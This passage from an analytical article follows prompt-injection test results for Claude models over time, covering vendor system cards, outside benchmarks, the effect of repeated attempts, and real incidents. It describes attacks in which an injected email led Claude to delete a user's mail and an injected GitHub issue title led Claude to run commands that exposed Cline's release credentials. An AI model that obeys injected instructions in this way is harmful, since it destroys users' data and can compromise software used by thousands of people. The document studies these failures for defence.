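| August 2025 | Chrome pilot | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | All attempts, 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
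| August 2026 | Opus 5 | Attacks by professional testers | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | Attacks by professional testers | not given | 0.3% |

The earliest computer use figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. The card gives the share of attacks blocked, 71% without safeguards and 89% with them, rather than the share that succeeded. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which took them from that model's system card.

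Anthropic's July 2026 test used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade refines its attacks based on what has worked, and it optimised them directly against the 14 test scenarios. This test gives the firmest evidence of improvement because Anthropic ran it on several models. With no safeguards in place, Shade succeeded in 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and broke 7 of the 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 0.54% of attempts and broke one. The February percentages for Opus 4.6 correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so that test probably had the same number of scenarios, though the attacks may have changed.

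Claude was initially more vulnerable when browsing. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers and described an attack that had worked before the new defences. While processing a user's inbox, Claude read an email claiming that messages needed to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and that no further confirmation was necessary, and it deleted the user's emails. Anthropic's safeguards at the time cut the overall attack success rate by about half, to 11.2%, which Willison (2025) called "still a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that releasing such a tool without completely reliable protection could be a good idea.

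A year later, citing its improved defences, Anthropic made the extension available on every paid plan and let Claude act in the browser without approval for each step. On the current browsing test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with both probes and action checks running. A few succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic judged low in severity.

The zero is impressive but less precise than it looks. The July system card describes the browsing test as 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The zero also applies to Anthropic's own browsing product with its strongest safeguards on. For developers who build on the computer use tool, as they did in 2024, the computer use figures are more relevant, and they show that attacks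 still succeeded in one scenario with probes running.

Newer and more capable models have not always been more resistant. Without safeguards, the browsing attacks in the July system card succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, but only 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Yet Mythos 5 resisted computer use attacks better than Sonnet 5 did. Auto mode reduced the success rate of the browsing attacks to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and to zero for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, so for some models the classifiers provide most of the protection.

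These differences are a reason not to assume Opus 5's results hold for its successors. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but it also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newer Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and that model's resistance has to be judged on its own results.

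### Why the figures do not form one trend

Anthropic changed the model, the attacks, the safeguards and the way it counted successes between the browsing tests that gave 11.2%, 1.4% and zero, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Opus 4.5's measured resistance depends heavily on the test. In November 2025, the safeguards cut its attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. On the harder test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, which used better attacks, the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 cut the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Some of the difference between the two tests may come from changes in how Claude reasoned and how Anthropic graded the results. Still, anyone who relied on the 1.4% figure in late 2025 would have had too much confidence in the product.

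Anthropic retired the older test because it had become too easy. No attack in it succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without the classifiers. This is progress against known attacks, but attackers can write new ones.

In coding tasks, VentureBeat reported no successful attacks on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The July system card gives an attack success rate of 7.03% for the later Opus 4.8. Readers can't tell from these two figures alone whether the newer model is worse at resisting attacks or the attacker got better at making them.

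Attack success rates are usually much higher per scenario than per attempt. Against Opus 5, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, but they broke one scenario in 14, or about 7%. Some of the browsing figures also exclude attacks that Claude never encountered, for instance because it did not open the hostile email. Those figures are a cleaner measure of how the model responds to an attack, but they do not measure how likely a user is to be harmed.

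### What happens over repeated attempts

A small chance of success grows quickly if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and about a 63% chance within 100.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success within ten attempts would be 38%, close to the measured 33.6%. Within 100 attempts it would be more than 99%, but the measured rate was 63%.

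The formula fails because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Once the attacker has broken the easy ones, further attempts target situations where Claude nearly always resists. Opus 5 is an extreme case, since its 0.54% attack success rate amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. Shade succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13. If the chance of success had been the same in every scenario, Shade would probably have broken nine of them.

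Attacks succeed more often in some scenarios than in others. This helps users in the scenarios that are hard to attack, but it also means that the average rate understates the danger when attackers can choose the scenario. If 10,000 agents opened a hostile page, about 25 would obey it at the average rate for Opus 5 with probes, 0.25%. If the attacker had built the page around the one weak scenario, where the rate with probes was about 3.5%, about 350 would obey it.

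Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker, who may learn from each failure and do better on the next attempt. Anthropic gives two reasons to expect real attackers to do worse than its testers. Real attackers don't know exactly how their target has set up Claude, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both reasons are fair, but they are weaker when an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on it in private.

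### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic chooses its own tests, so outside results are a useful check. For *RedTeamCUA* (2025), Liao, Jones and colleagues at Ohio State University connected a simulated Ubuntu computer, based on OSWorld, to working copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. They planted instructions on the websites and checked whether the agent caused harm on the computer, for example by deleting a file or sending out private data. Rehberger's 2024 attack took the same route from web page to operating system.

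The team combined nine ordinary tasks with 24 attacker goals and four variations in wording to make 864 test cases. In the main test, the agent started on the page that held the injected text, so that failing to find the page would not count as resistance. The attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against Operator, OpenAI's agent.

Some agents avoided doing harm only because they weren't capable enough to complete the attack. In the worst case, an agent tried to carry out the attacker's goal 92.5% of the time but often failed to finish. This accidental protection disappears as models improve. In a smaller set of tasks where agents had to find their own way to the hostile page, attacks succeeded 48% of the time against Claude Opus 4 and 60% against the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

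In Anthropic's November 2025 browsing test, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 13.8% without safeguards. The two tests differ in too many ways to conclude that either figure is wrong, but the gap shows that a single percentage is a poor measure of a model's general resistance. RedTeamCUA's published results are for models now more than a year old, and Opus 5 would very likely do better.

Anthropic's models compare well with their rivals. On a Gray Swan benchmark in the July 2026 system card, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But that benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". It has also found that human researchers consistently discover attacks that automated systems miss. In July, it was still setting up a programme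 to pay outsiders to attack Opus 5 directly.

Rehberger reported in August 2026 that asking Claude Code to summarise a website led it to run his code in three or four of five attempts, although a commissioned test had found no successful attacks. Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. The attack targeted auto mode, and Anthropic had responded to it by calling the behaviour intended.

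### Harm to real users

Prompt injection has also affected people outside tests. One of the clearest cases involved Cline, an open-source coding agent, in February 2026. Cline's developers used Claude to sort the problem reports filed on the project's public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and its title became part of Claude's prompt.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in a title could make Claude run commands in this automated workflow. An attacker could then get the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions of its software. Khan made the weakness public on 9 February. On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer.

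According to Cline's security advisory, the altered version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded about 4,000 times. The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found nothing else harmful in the release. But whoever published it could have included an implant instead.

In a browsing attack, the victim's own agent reads the hostile text, and the attack harms the computer that the agent is operating. In Cline's case, the agent that read the injected title belonged to the developers, and users received the unwanted software through an ordinary installation. A user who kept their own agent in a container, confirmed its every action and never let it open an unfamiliar page would still have received OpenClaw by installing that version of Cline. The attacker also needed only one agent to obey to reach thousands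 of computers, whereas a hostile web page has to succeed against each visiting agent separately.
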